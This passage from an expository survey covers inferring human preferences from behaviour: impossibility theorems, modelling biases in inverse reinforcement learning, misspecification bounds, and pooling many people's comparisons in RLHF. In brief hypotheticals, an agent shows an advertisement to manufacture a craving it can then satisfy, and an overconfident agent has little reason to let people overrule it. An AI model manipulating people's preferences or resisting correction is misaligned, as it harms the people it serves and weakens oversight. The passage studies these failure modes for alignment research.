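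Armstrong and Mindermann (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, turned this difficulty into a theorem. They describe a person by two things, a reward function R and a *planner* p. The planner is the process, mistakes included, that turns what the person wants into what the person does:

p(R) = π

Here π is the person's policy, which the agent knows completely. The agent has to infer the pair (p, R) from π. Earlier methods assumed one particular planner, the noisily rational rule. Armstrong and Mindermann ask what happens when the agent doesn't know the planner.

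Their first theorem is that for any policy and any reward function, some planner maps that reward function to that policy. The proof is short, because one such planner ignores the reward function and always produces the same policy. Behaviour alone therefore rules out no reward function. A second environment could help to separate reward functions that differ by potential shaping, but it can't help here because the policy π already includes what the person would do everywhere.

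Here are four pairs that all produce someone who eats cake every day. Armstrong and Mindermann call pairs like the first three degenerate.

| How the person chooses | What the food is worth to them | What an agent would order |
|---|---|---|
| By fixed habit, whatever they want | Cake 0, fruit 0 | Either |
| By taking whatever is best right now | Cake 1, fruit 0 | Cake |
| By taking whatever is worst right now | Cake −1, fruit 0 | Fruit |
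| By counting later effects at half their value | Cake 0.5 now and −0.8 later, fruit 0 | Fruit |

In the first pair, the person has no preferences. In the second, they want exactly what they do in every situation, so they never make a mistake. In the third, they want the opposite of what they do, so they get everything wrong. All three pairs also fit the rest of the person's life. If the person always waits for a gap in the traffic before crossing, the third pair gives waiting a reward of −1, and an agent that accepted this pair would encourage them to step into the road without waiting.

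The fourth pair is closer to how most people would describe a daily cake eater. Eating cake leaves this person 0.3 worse off overall, but they count only half of the later harm, so they judge it to be a gain of 0.1. Nothing in the record favours this explanation over the other three.

A Bayesian agent can't avoid the problem. To calculate how probable the behaviour is under a given reward function, it has to average over planners, which requires a prior probability for each. Armstrong and Mindermann compare the problem to Hume's argument that no collection of facts about what is the case implies what ought to be.

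Armstrong and Mindermann also consider how large an agent's regret (its lost reward) could be. They apply to preferences a result that Tom Everitt and colleagues proved in 2017 for an agent that sees a corrupted version of the reward. Whatever the agent does, there is some reward function for which its regret is at least half the largest possible regret.

In the lunch example, suppose each food is worth between −1 and 1. An agent that always orders cake could lose 2 compared with ordering the better food, if cake is worth −1 and fruit 1. Tossing a coin instead limits the average loss to 1, and no strategy has a better worst case, even with a complete record of the person's lunches.

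This bound is a worst case over every conceivable reward function. An agent that considered it unlikely that people want to be ill could do much better than a coin toss on most days, but it would need to hold that belief before seeing the recorded choices.

Agents that can influence people face a further problem, because a complete policy also includes what people do after being manipulated. Suppose an agent could show a contented fruit eater an advertisement that leaves them craving cake. The behaviour would fit either of two explanations: the person has always wanted cake in such situations, or the advertisement overrode a lasting preference for fruit. Suppose the agent gives the first explanation a probability of only 1%, and leaving the person alone is worth 1. If the craving is very easy to satisfy, feeding it might be worth 20 under the first explanation and 0.9 under the second. Showing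 the advertisement would then have an expected value of 1.09, which is higher than leaving the person alone. Armstrong and Mindermann think such cases are plausible because the agent chooses which craving to create.

### Why simplicity does not help

Scientists often have data that fit countless theories, and they usually choose the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann's main result is that choosing the simplest theory doesn't let the agent separate a person's preferences from their mistakes. They measure the complexity of a planner and reward function by their Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that describes both.

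A short instruction, "apply the planner to the reward function", turns the simplest pair that fits the person's behaviour into the policy. Another short instruction turns the policy into a degenerate pair, for example by giving a reward of 1 to whatever the policy does and 0 to everything else. If the simplest pair takes a million bits to describe and these conversions add at most 100, then each of the three degenerate pairs in the table takes at most 1,000,100 bits, which is close to the minimum. In a short talk about the result, Armstrong said that the simplest explanations of human behaviour tend to be things like "humans are fully rational".

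The same reasoning applies to a reward function and its negative. If a reward function and a planner fit the record, reversing the sign of every reward gives another fit, provided the planner reverses the signs again before it chooses, because the two reversals cancel. For the fourth person in the table, the reversed version gets −0.5 from cake now and +0.8 later, counts later effects at half their value, and picks whatever looks worst. This person also eats cake every day, but an agent serving them should order cake instead of fruit. The two descriptions are almost equally long, since a program that finds the smallest number in a list is no longer than one that finds the largest.

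Armstrong and Mindermann prove both results by assuming that the programming language can express the conversions briefly. They call such a language reasonable and argue that ordinary languages qualify because each conversion needs only a few basic operations. But there is no agreed definition of a reasonable language. Someone could design a language in which the true planner and reward function have the code "0" and every alternative has an enormously long code, though they would already need to know the true planner and reward function.

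Even in an ordinary language, "almost as simple" leaves a gap. Under the usual simplicity prior, each extra bit halves an explanation's probability, so an explanation that is 10 bits longer is about 1,000 times less likely. If the true pair happened to be the shortest way to describe a person's behaviour, the degenerate pairs would each be slightly longer, and the agent might prefer the true one after all. To exclude this, Armstrong and Mindermann need the reasonable pair, meaning one that agrees with human judgements about who is being irrational and when, to be clearly more complex than the simplest. They state this as a conjecture and offer three arguments for it:

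- A reasonable pair has to specify the size of every bias in every situation. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. The degenerate pairs contain no such detail, because they describe people as never making mistakes or as always making them.
- Judgements about rationality vary. Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky found in 1974 that people disagreed about the rational answer to a well-known puzzle about gambles, and that some changed their minds after hearing arguments. A reasonable pair would therefore contain information about whoever was judging as well as about the person they judged.
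- Philosophers and economists have looked for a simple method of getting from behaviour to preferences for a very long time and haven't found one.

None of these arguments is conclusive. The first shows that a reasonable pair is complex, but the conjecture needs the pair to be more complex than human behaviour, which is complex too. *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities* (2022) summarises the theorem by saying that a planner and reward function together hold strictly more information than the policy. But more information doesn't imply more complexity, because a short program can generate a great deal of information. For example, the laws of physics and the starting state of the universe may be far shorter than a list of everything that ever happens, yet they contain more information, because they also determine what would have happened if things had been different.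 Physics also has its own degenerate explanation, in which the universe starts empty and a single law lists every later event, but few physicists worry about it.

The comparison with physics works only if a person's behaviour divides into a planner and a reward function as naturally as the universe seems to divide into laws and starting conditions. A brain may have no separate part that holds its reward function, and then the shortest program for the person's behaviour wouldn't divide this way. Somebody would still have to decide which parts of the program an agent should respect and which it should correct. So the objection weakens the argument for the conjecture but gives little reason to trust simplicity.

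The paper's third peer reviewer made a similar complaint about an earlier draft, objecting that the key assumption about complexity had no justification and that the constants in the proof might be large enough to make the result unimpressive (NeurIPS, 2018). The reviewer found the authors' response convincing and raised the score. The reviewer still saw little new in the regret bound, which Everitt's team had already proved, and considered the result about simplicity the real contribution.

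Changing the definition of simplicity doesn't obviously help. Armstrong and Mindermann sketch a proof that the habit explanation remains close to the simplest even if running time counts as well as length. Penalising only complicated reward functions favours the explanation that the person has no preferences, since its reward function is as simple as possible. Penalising only complicated planners favours the explanation that the person always takes what is best right now. Requiring the planner and the reward function to be about equally complex would exclude all three degenerate pairs, but it would still allow an explanation in which a person eats cake out of habit on weekdays and, at weekends, because they want exactly that.

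### Where the missing assumptions could come from

People work out one another's preferences all the time, and they often agree. A colleague who sees the cake eater sigh and take another slice may well guess that the eater regrets it. Armstrong and Mindermann accept this, but point out that their theorem applies to people too. If people succeed, they must share assumptions that they didn't get from observation alone. These *normative assumptions*, as Armstrong and Mindermann call them, are beliefs about which reward functions are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour.

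So an agent with the right assumptions can infer preferences. Getting those assumptions into a machine is harder, because people use them without being able to write them down, much as they recognise faces. The assumptions also differ between cultures. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a 1984 study by Joan Miller, which found that Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. Even if people agree about the cake eater, they could still be wrong.

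Asking people what they want does not by itself separate preferences from mistakes, because their answers are also behaviour and the table already contains them. Suppose the cake eater says "I wish I ate less cake". Under the second explanation, in which the person wants exactly what they do, they want to say this and also want to eat the cake. To count the statement as evidence of a mistake, the agent must assume that such statements are usually sincere and well informed. That assumption is modest and would make a great deal of evidence usable, but it isn't quite enough, since people's reports of their own values can change with the order of the questions.

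Brain science might still help, because the theorem covers only a full map from inputs to outputs, which Armstrong's post *Learning human preferences* calls black-box knowledge. Armstrong and Mindermann use a hand of poker to illustrate what looking inside could add. Alice has a full house, and Bob can beat her only if he holds the two remaining tens. That is unlikely, but he has been betting very confidently. Alice calls. She may want the money and have worked out the odds from the cards. Or she may be attracted to Bob, want to flatter him by letting him win, and believe from his confidence that he will. In this hand, the two reward functions are exact opposites, and both lead her to call.

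If Alice were a program, someone could read her code. One version estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if it is above one half, while the other estimates it from Bob's behaviour and calls if it is below one half. A reader could tell the two motives apart, provided that the variable named "chance of winning" really represents that. Neurons have no such labels, so a neuroscientist would first have to establish what each pattern of activity represents, and would need a theory of which patterns count as wanting. Watching Alice play other hands would also help in practice, but only because observers already assume so much about how people play poker.

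Knowing a person's planner as well as their policy is not always enough to deduce their preferences, though *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities* assumes it is. If the planner is a fixed habit, it ignores the reward function, so knowing it reveals nothing about what the person wants. Even if the planner is perfectly rational, reward functions that differ only by potential shaping lead to the same policy, so they can't be told apart.

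Christiano thinks evolution gives the wrong standard for separating preferences from mistakes, even though using it requires no human judgement. The most likely principled answer to what the human brain optimises is something like reproductive success, and few people want an agent to maximise their number of descendants. Armstrong and Mindermann consider a subtler version, in which apparent biases are efficient uses of limited thinking in the conditions where humans evolved. The cake eater's sweet tooth, for example, might be a sensible response to scarce sugar. An agent could learn something about human planning from this, but using it to infer what people want assumes that human goals roughly match what evolution selects for, which Armstrong and Mindermann say is certainly false.

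The first NeurIPS reviewer questioned how much this matters, because the paper reports no experiments with people and engineers mostly use inverse reinforcement learning to reproduce the behaviour of someone who is already good at a task. Existing methods do that well even though they may not recover the true reward function. For example, Google's route planner only has to suggest roads that drivers would choose anyway. The theorem still holds under this objection, but it matters only for agents that are supposed to improve on human decisions, which are the ones Christiano was worried about.

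For those agents, Armstrong and Mindermann hope that data and a few assumptions about the planner and the reward function will be enough. Armstrong's later research agenda starts from small comparisons in people's mental models, such as "A is better than B". According to *Some comments on Stuart Armstrong's research agenda v0.9*, the agenda then combines these comparisons into one utility function, starting with people's preferences about their own preferences. The cake eater's wish to want less cake would presumably come before the craving.

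Assumptions that are nearly right may not be good enough. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) considers an agent that learns from choices that reflect both what people want for its own sake and what they want because it leads to something else. For example, the cake eater might go to the cake counter mainly because friends sit beside it. In the paper's main example, an agent that confuses means with ends even slightly behaves very badly by the person's own standards.

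The agent's assumption about how people err also matters. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) studies people who are still learning to choose well. If the agent assumes only that their average losses shrink towards zero, it isn't guaranteed to recover their preferences, because their choices may reveal too little about how they rank the options they reject. Assuming that they are noisily rational gives a guarantee, but the paper notes that real people don't fit this assumption, since a perfectly noisily rational person would have to know the exact value of every option.

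## Modelling human error, and the cost of modelling it wrongly

Behaviour alone cannot rule out any reward function, so an agent designed to improve on someone's choices has to assume something about the mistakes that person makes. Psychologists have described many systematic mistakes, and a programmer can write one of them into the choice model so that the agent accounts for it when inferring preferences.

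### Writing the mistake down

The daily cake eater gets 0.5 from cake at once, loses 0.8 later, and counts the later loss at half its value. *Hyperbolic discounting*, a common psychological model of impatience, produces this behaviour. It divides the value of anything d days away by 1 + kd, where k measures impatience. If k is 1 and the harm comes the next day, cake at the counter seems worth 0.5 − 0.8/2 = 0.1. A day earlier, it seems worth 0.5/2 − 0.8/3, or about −0.02. So this person plans the day before to have fruit, but eats cake at the counter.

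Someone who halved the value of everything for each day of delay would also eat the cake, but they would have planned to, since 0.5/2 − 0.8/4 is still positive. An agent with information about both the plan and the lunch can therefore distinguish these two kinds of impatience.

*Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) presents an algorithm based on this idea. The paper distinguishes naive people, who expect to stick to their plans, from sophisticated people, who know they may not. In its example, Alice sets out for a vegetarian café by the shortest path, passes a doughnut shop and goes in. Beth has similar tastes but foresees the temptation, so she takes a longer road. Alice's route makes little sense whichever food she prefers, because an identical doughnut shop was closer to where she started. A noisily rational model can only treat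 her route as random error.

The algorithm computes a posterior over many combinations of tastes, beliefs, impatience and randomness, so it can assign probability to more than one explanation of the same behaviour. For example, Beth may have been walking to a noodle shop without knowing that it was closed.

In one test, a person ate doughnuts on two trips and went to the café on a third. The algorithm put the probability that they preferred the café at 0.59, whereas a version without inconsistent discounting concluded that they preferred doughnuts. Evans and colleagues asked 50 people the same question, and 54% chose the café. The margin of error was 7 points, so this is weak evidence that people reason as the algorithm does. A larger experiment gives better support. In it, 120 people saw earlier trips that suggested a liking for the café, then judged explanations of routes like Alice's and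 Beth's. They rated temptation the most plausible.

The walkers were invented, so these experiments compare the algorithm's inferences with onlookers' opinions, not with anyone's actual preferences. If onlookers are too quick to blame temptation, an algorithm that agrees with them will make the same error.

### Learning the planner from data

A programmer who specifies one human bias in advance may choose the wrong one. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) describes a student who starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline after several late nights. The student probably underestimated the work. An agent that attributes the missed deadline to impatience instead might conclude that the student enjoys writing at night, and delete the draft so that the student can write it again.

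Shah and colleagues tried to learn the planner itself, using a neural network that takes a map and a reward function and produces a policy. Training adjusts the network until its policies match the person's. The researchers can then hold the network fixed and adjust the reward function until the network reproduces what the person did on another map.

Because of the impossibility theorem, this can't work without further assumptions. Shah and colleagues assume that people plan the same way across similar tasks. They also assume either that the agent already knows the rewards for some tasks, or that the person is close to optimal. When they assume the person is close to optimal, they first train the network to imitate a perfect planner and then let it adapt to the person.

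They tested the method on simulated people, whose preferences they knew because they had set them. These people moved around small grids. There were six types: optimal, overconfident, underconfident, short-sighted, naive about their own impatience, and sophisticated about it. Each type came with and without random noise, which made twelve in all. The score is the reward an agent earns by planning with the inferred reward function, as a share of the maximum.

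| What the network learned from | Average score |
|---|---|
| Simulated optimal people only | 67.0% |
| Simulated noisily rational people only | 79.7% |
| The person, with rewards known for some tasks | 89.5% |
| The person, after starting from a perfect planner | 86.4% |
| The person, with neither kind of help | 2.6% |

Without either kind of help, the network predicted people's moves best. It predicted 72% of the optimal person's moves on new maps, compared with 64% for the network that started from a perfect planner. But the rewards it inferred were almost useless. This supports Christiano's argument that an agent can model behaviour more accurately without getting any closer to knowing what someone wants.

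The networks also planned poorly, which lowered their scores. When the person acted optimally, the learned planners scored about 87%, compared with 98.1% for an exact planning calculation. But the exact calculation scored only 8.7% when the person was simply noisy. Shah and colleagues concluded that agents would need a mixture of learning and known biases, at least until networks became better at planning.

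### People who are still learning

Some mistakes disappear with practice. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* considers a film viewer who tries several genres before discovering that they like thrillers. The viewer finds out how good each film was, but the agent inferring their preferences sees only which films they chose.

Suppose the agent assumes only that the viewer's average loss per choice shrinks towards zero. It can then do nearly as well as the viewer by always recommending whatever they chose last. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, its total loss exceeds the viewer's by at most 1. But if the viewer watches only thrillers, the agent won't learn what to suggest when the thrillers run out.

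An agent can learn much more if the viewer gradually becomes noisily rational. It estimates the difference in value between two genres by taking the logarithm of each genre's share of the choices, subtracting one from the other, and dividing by β. Suppose thrillers are worth 1 more than comedies, β is 1, and the viewer picks both equally often for the first 100 films, then chooses thrillers 73% of the time. After 200 films, thrillers make up about 62% of the choices, and the agent estimates a difference of 0.47. After 1,000 films the estimate is 0.89, and it keeps approaching 1 as the first 100 choices become a smaller part of the record.

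The paper proves a general limit on this error. If the viewer learns at a typical rate and the agent knows β, the agent's average error shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of choices. The limit is weaker when the viewer rarely picks some of the options.

### When a known mistake reveals more

An agent can often learn more from a person with a known bias than from a perfectly rational one. Suppose the agent knows that eating cake gives a benefit of 0.5 now but doesn't know whether the later harm is 0.8 or 1.2. A rational person refuses the cake in both cases, so the agent learns nothing about the harm from watching them. Someone who counts later harm at half its value eats the cake if the harm is 0.8 and refuses it if the harm is 1.2. An agent that knows about this bias can therefore tell from a single choice which value is correct.

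*Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) found the same effect in simulations. It measured the effect by *mutual information*, the amount by which knowing someone's policy reduces uncertainty about their reward function. People with different preferences often do the same thing if they are rational, but some biases make them behave differently from one another.

In one simulation, a driver merging into traffic had one of four equally likely reward functions, which is two bits of uncertainty. A driver who planned seven steps ahead behaved much the same under all four, and this behaviour revealed less than a hundredth of a bit. A driver who planned only three steps ahead would go off the road to overtake if speed mattered enough to them, and their behaviour revealed about one bit.

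Chan and colleagues also simulated eight kinds of departure from rationality in small random decision problems. With enough data, seven of them made preferences easier to infer, at some strength, than perfect rationality did. The exception was a distorted sense of gains and losses. Many other strengths made inference harder, so the result doesn't mean that mistakes generally help.

The advantage also disappears if the agent models the mistake wrongly. In the cake example, an agent that assumed the person was rational would see them eat cake and conclude that the later harm was below 0.5. Chan and colleagues found that treating a biased person as noisily rational could be worse than ignoring their behaviour and keeping the prior. But rough knowledge of the bias helped a great deal. Knowing the type of bias without its strength was often enough, and even the wrong model of short-sightedness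 did better than noisy rationality. The people in the study were all simulated with one bias each, while real people have several at once.

### More confident and no less wrong

Collecting more choices doesn't correct a mistaken choice model. Suppose a less consistent cake eater has a β of 5. Cake is really worth 0.3 less to them than fruit, but at the counter it seems worth 0.1 more, so they choose it about 62% of the time. An agent that assumes noisy rationality, with the correct β, considers two hypotheses. It expects them to choose cake on about 62% of days if cake is better by 0.1, and on about 18% if cake is worse by 0.3.

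| Lunches | Lunches with cake | Odds that cake is better, assuming noisy rationality | Odds if the agent allows for discounted harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6 | 72 to 1 | 1 to 1 |
| 20 | 12 | 5,100 to 1 | 1 to 1 |
| 30 | 18 | 370,000 to 1 | 1 to 1 |

The last column is for an agent that compares two explanations. In one, cake is better by 0.1 and the person makes only random mistakes. In the other, cake is worse by 0.3 and the person gives later harm half its proper weight. Both explanations predict cake on 62% of days, so the odds stay even. This agent is less confident than the other one, but it isn't wrong, and it has a reason to look for different evidence, such as what the person planned to eat the day before.

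If the first agent estimated the value of cake directly, it would settle on 0.1. After 1,000 lunches the standard error would be about 0.013, so the true value would be about 30 standard errors away. Checking the agent's predictions wouldn't expose the problem, because they are accurate. An agent this confident would also have little incentive to ask the person or let them overrule it.

The film viewer's mistakes faded, so later choices corrected the earlier ones, but the cake eater makes the same mistake at every lunch.

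### How wrong a choice model can be

The link between preferences and behaviour is too complicated for any model to capture fully, so the practical question is how much error an agent can tolerate. In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2022) work out exact conditions for the three standard choice models. They ask whether the inferred reward function has the same best policies as the true one, and whether it ranks all policies in the same order. They assume unlimited data, so more observations can't repair any failure they find.

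| Assumed choice model | When the best policies are still right | When the ranking of all policies is still right |
|---|---|---|
| Always optimal | Only if the model is exactly right | Not guaranteed even then |
| Noisy, but planning as if later choices will be perfect | If the person picks the best options most often in every situation, and every option sometimes | If only β is wrong |
| Noisy, and allowing for noise in later choices | If only the amount of noise is wrong, and in some other cases with no simple description | If only the amount of noise is wrong |

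The middle row's condition for finding the best policies allows many kinds of error. An agent that assumes noisy rationality will still find them if the person is careful at work and careless at home, or makes small errors more often than large ones. The condition excludes anyone who usually chooses the worse option in some situation, as the cake eater does at lunch, so the assumption works poorly for habitual mistakes.

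None of the three models is safe if the agent is wrong about how heavily the person discounts the future or what results they expect from their actions. Skalse and Abate were surprised that this was true of discounting, because researchers often choose the discount factor somewhat arbitrarily.

*Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) shows that a slightly wrong discount factor can cause a large error in the inferred reward function. The paper measures the distance between two reward functions on a scale from 0 to 1, where 0 means that they rank all policies identically. However small the error in the discount factor, the inferred reward function is not guaranteed to be closer than 0.5 to the true one, and at that distance two reward functions are almost unrelated. The same is true of errors in the transition probabilities.

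Small errors in the observed behaviour can also cause large errors in the inferred reward. Suppose β is 1 and a driver values one road 0.01 more than another. They would take it 50.25% of the time, or 49.75% if their preference were reversed, so an error of half a percentage point is enough to reverse the inferred preference. The distance measure counts this as a complete reversal because it ignores how strong preferences are, even though the driver would hardly care which road they took.

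### A more hopeful result

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) begin *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* by proving that when actions vary continuously, as steering angles do, a choice model can be arbitrarily close to the truth and still lead to a huge error in the inferred reward. For the proof, they construct a hypothetical person who is unusually likely to take the exact actions in the record, but not nearby ones. If the record contained a steering angle of 12.41 degrees, this person would favour 12.41 but not 12.40 or 12.42. Real biases are unlikely to fit a dataset so closely.

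They then prove that, under two further assumptions, a better choice model guarantees a smaller limit on the error:

expected squared error in the reward ≤ (2/c) × divergence

The divergence measures how far the assumed choice probabilities are from the person's real ones, averaged over the situations the person encounters. The number c measures how sharply the fit to the data worsens as the reward function moves away from the best one. Halving the divergence halves the limit. The proof requires that c be above zero everywhere, a condition called strong log-concavity, and that a single reward function fit the data best. Hong and colleagues give a simple navigation problem in which strong log-concavity fails.

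Skalse and Abate object that most real problems have no single best-fitting reward function, and that nobody has shown when strong log-concavity holds. They also object to measuring error by squared distance, since two reward functions can be close by this measure yet rank all policies in opposite orders.

The two sets of results are compatible because they cover different lists of candidate reward functions. Skalse and Abate's worst cases for discounting use reward functions that differ only by potential shaping, like those of the three commuters who all stopped at the café equally often. Switching between such functions doesn't change the fit, so c would be zero and the limit on the error would be infinite. Hong and colleagues exclude such cases by assumption. An agent can rely on their guarantee if its list is narrow enough to leave out these cases but still contains the true reward function.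 That is realistic when the agent has to find one unknown number, but much harder when it has to learn what someone wants from life.

Hong and colleagues' experiments are of the easy kind. In one, ten people played Lunar Lander, a game in which the player lands a spacecraft on a pad. The agent had to infer the pad's position, which the researchers knew. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. The researchers trained a policy to imitate the players and treated it as the true human policy. They then started with a model of a nearly perfect pilot and gradually mixed in the imitation policy. The error in the inferred position fell as the model improved, and there was no sign that a small error in the model could cause a large one in the reward.

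This result is encouraging because the mistakes came from real people. But the researchers improved the model by mixing in the correct answer, which nobody has when the human policy is unknown. Correcting one bias while leaving another in place may not produce the same steady progress.

### From a wrong reward to a bad outcome

The harm also depends on what the agent does with its learned reward. Suppose an agent believes that each slice of cake is worth 0.1 more than fruit when it is really worth 0.3 less. If it orders one slice, the person loses 0.3. If it can fill the house with cake and the person eats ten slices a day, they lose 3 a day, even if the tenth slice does no more damage than the first. The error in the reward is the same in both cases, but the more capable agent does more harm.

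Hong and colleagues measured errors in the reward instead of the resulting losses for a similar reason. Some environments amplify small differences between the learned and true rewards, so they could not bound the loss without knowing where the agent would act. Skalse and Abate cite a related result by Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2020), who showed that, under certain assumptions, optimising a reward function that omits some of the things that matter can lead to an outcome that is arbitrarily bad under the true reward function.

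Skalse and Abate recommend inspecting learned rewards before using them, combining behaviour with other kinds of evidence, and using planning methods that allow for a wrong reward. The worst-case planning in inverse reward design is one such method, but it protects only against reward functions the agent still considers possible. After thirty lunches, the agent that assumed noisy rationality would almost never sample the true value of cake from its posterior, so it would order the cake even if it planned cautiously.

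## Combining the choices of many people and many moments

The cake eater was one person with one set of preferences, but the record that Russell wants machines to learn from comes from billions of people who disagree and who change over their lives. Developers who train language models on people's comparisons between answers usually pool the comparisons and fit a single reward function, as if one person had made them all. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, call this imaginary person a "mythical user".

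### One reward function for everyone

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term *hidden context* for anything that affects people's answers but is missing from the data, such as who gave each answer or what instructions they had. It proves that if every pair of options is equally likely to come up, the reward function fitted to the pooled answers ranks the options by *Borda count*, a voting rule that gives an option a point each time a voter ranks it above another option.

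Suppose 100 people compare three answers. Sixty of them rank the answers A, B, C, and forty rank them B, C, A.

| Answer | Points from the 60 | Points from the 40 | Borda count |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 120 | 0 | 120 |
| B | 60 | 80 | 140 |
| C | 0 | 40 | 40 |

B gets the highest reward, although 60 of the 100 people prefer A to B. The fit is best when each answer's predicted number of wins equals its actual number, much as the IRL loop settles when predicted and observed averages match. An answer's predicted wins rise with its reward, so the answer with the most wins gets the highest reward. B's fitted reward is about 0.31 above A's, and A's is about 1.24 above C's. These rewards predict that B beats A in 58% of comparisons, but the actual figure is 40%.

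Majority rule isn't obviously better, since forty people put A last and nobody puts B last. The right choice depends on how much people care. Suppose the sixty value A at 1, B at 0.9 and C at 0, while the forty value B at 1, C at 0.5 and A at 0. The average value is then 0.94 for B and 0.6 for A. If the sixty value B at only 0.1, B's average falls to 0.46, below A's. But if people always pick the answer they prefer, their comparisons are identical in both cases. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no algorithm can always recover the ranking by average value from such data, however much of it there is.

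Siththaranjan and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that advises American students on college admissions. Most of its users are well off and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a form of aid for low-income students. Training on users' feedback makes the chatbot mention the grant less, which helps most users slightly and badly hurts the students who need it. Giving more weight to strong preferences would fix this case, but the researchers warn that catering to whoever has the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

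Random mistakes provide some information about how strong people's preferences are, but not enough. Gölz and colleagues prove that when each person makes one noisily rational comparison and values lie between 0 and 1, any method has populations for which the best answer is worth, on average, at least β/2 times as much as what the method delivers. This factor is about 2.5 at β = 5, and it grows with β because more consistent choosers reveal less about how much they care. The usual method can do far worse when developers also keep the trained model close to the original, as they normally do. Nash learning from human feedback, which looks for answers that do well in a vote against any other, has the best possible worst case and would pick A in the example. These results describe worst cases, so they don't show how much real users lose.

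The pooled result also depends on which answers the developers show people. B beats A in the example only because of its wins against C. If A and B appeared equally often and C made up less than a fifth of the answers shown, A would come first. Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, found the same sensitivity in a survey that asked 5,101 people how likely they were to consider an electric car. They estimated rewards for Republicans, Democrats and everyone else. The average reward favoured "not at all likely", but Borda count put the next answer up the scale first, although it was no group's favourite. A moderate change in the mix of alternatives changed the Borda winner.

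Borda count can also reward lying. If the sixty claimed to rank the answers A, C, B, then B would drop to 80 points and A would win. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) studies rules that remove this incentive. Its main example is to pick one person at random and follow their ranking, which gives no one a reason to lie but ignores everyone else's ranking.

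### What a split vote means

Siththaranjan and colleagues propose learning a distribution of values for each answer instead of a single number. A wide distribution is a sign that something missing from the data affects people's judgements. The system can then avoid answers with bad values at the low end of their distributions.

They tested this on a dataset in which people had judged half of the comparisons by helpfulness and half by harmlessness. The reward models trained on both halves received no labels showing which standard was used for each comparison. The test used jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer.

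| Reward model | Preferred the harmful answer | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on helpfulness only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Trained on harmlessness only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Trained on both, one number per answer | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Trained on both, a distribution per answer | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| The same, judging each answer by its lowest 1% | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The improvement came from caution, as it did in inverse reward design, and learning a distribution did not help by itself. The caution has a similar drawback, because the system will avoid a contested answer even when the people who object to it are wrong. *Steerable Pluralistic Policy Alignment from Anonymized Crowd Feedback* (2026) also notes that the method is mainly meant to detect hidden context and doesn't tailor behaviour to new users.

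Comparisons don't fully determine these distributions either. If each one is a bell curve, doubling every average and standard deviation leaves all the predicted choices unchanged. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) fixes the scale by adding labels for whether an answer is above a low threshold and whether it is above a high one. If 84% of judgements put an answer above a threshold at 0 and 16% put it above a threshold at 2, its average must be 1 and its standard deviation 1. This improved results on four real datasets. But the labels came from other reward models and language models acting as judges, so the thresholds reflect how those models rate quality.

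A wide distribution doesn't explain why people disagree. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (Saravanan, Salla and Kota, 2026) shows that an even split between two answers fits at least three explanations, and that developers need better questions to distinguish them.

| Why the vote splits evenly | Two people give different answers | One person, asked twice, gives different answers | People decline to choose when allowed |
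|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone picks at random | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| Half always pick A and half always pick B | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| Nobody has a preference, but the form demands one | 50% | 50% | 100% |

It makes sense to average the random pickers' choices and to treat the two settled camps separately. In the last case, the agent should ask a different question or leave the matter alone. Anonymous forced choices can't show which of these approaches is right. Repeating a question can mislead too. Saravanan and colleagues assume that a person's two answers are independent, but someone who remembers the first answer may repeat it for consistency, which makes a whim look like a settled view. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) considers an annotator who rates the same correct explanation 89 once and 15 another time, and suggests that there may be no stable preference to find.

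### Conflict within one person

One person's choices can also come from conflicting preferences. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) describes a party guest who has eaten nearly a whole bowl of crisps. A host who refills the bowl may be pleasing the guest or making things worse.

Their model describes someone scrolling through posts. An impulsive self carries on whenever a post appeals to it. Otherwise a reflective self decides whether to stay. The reflective self also decides whether to open the app, and it knows that impulse may keep it there too long. If the user opens the app, then

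expected number of posts = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

expected value = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

Here v is the value of a post to the reflective self while it is interested, and W is the value of spending the same time elsewhere. After each post, the reflective self stays interested with probability q. A post triggers the impulse to continue with probability p. The first term in each formula covers the time the reflective self wants to spend, and the second covers the time it is stuck. Suppose v is 1.4, W is 1 and q is 0.8.

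| p | Posts per session | Value to the user |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5 | 2 |
| 50% | 6 | 1 |
| 66% | 6.9 | 0.06 |
| 70% | 0 | 0 |

At 70% the reflective self expects to lose by opening the app, so it stays away. If a platform gradually raised p, sessions would get longer until the user abruptly quit. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that if the platform can change only p, the longest sessions leave the user with no benefit.

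Longer sessions can also mean better posts. If p is 0 and q rises from 0.8 to about 0.83, sessions again last 6 posts, but they are worth 2.4 instead of 1. Even a platform that cares only about its users can't tell the two cases apart from session length. The decision to open the app is better evidence in this model, because the reflective self makes it, but it shows only that the user expected the visit to be worth something.

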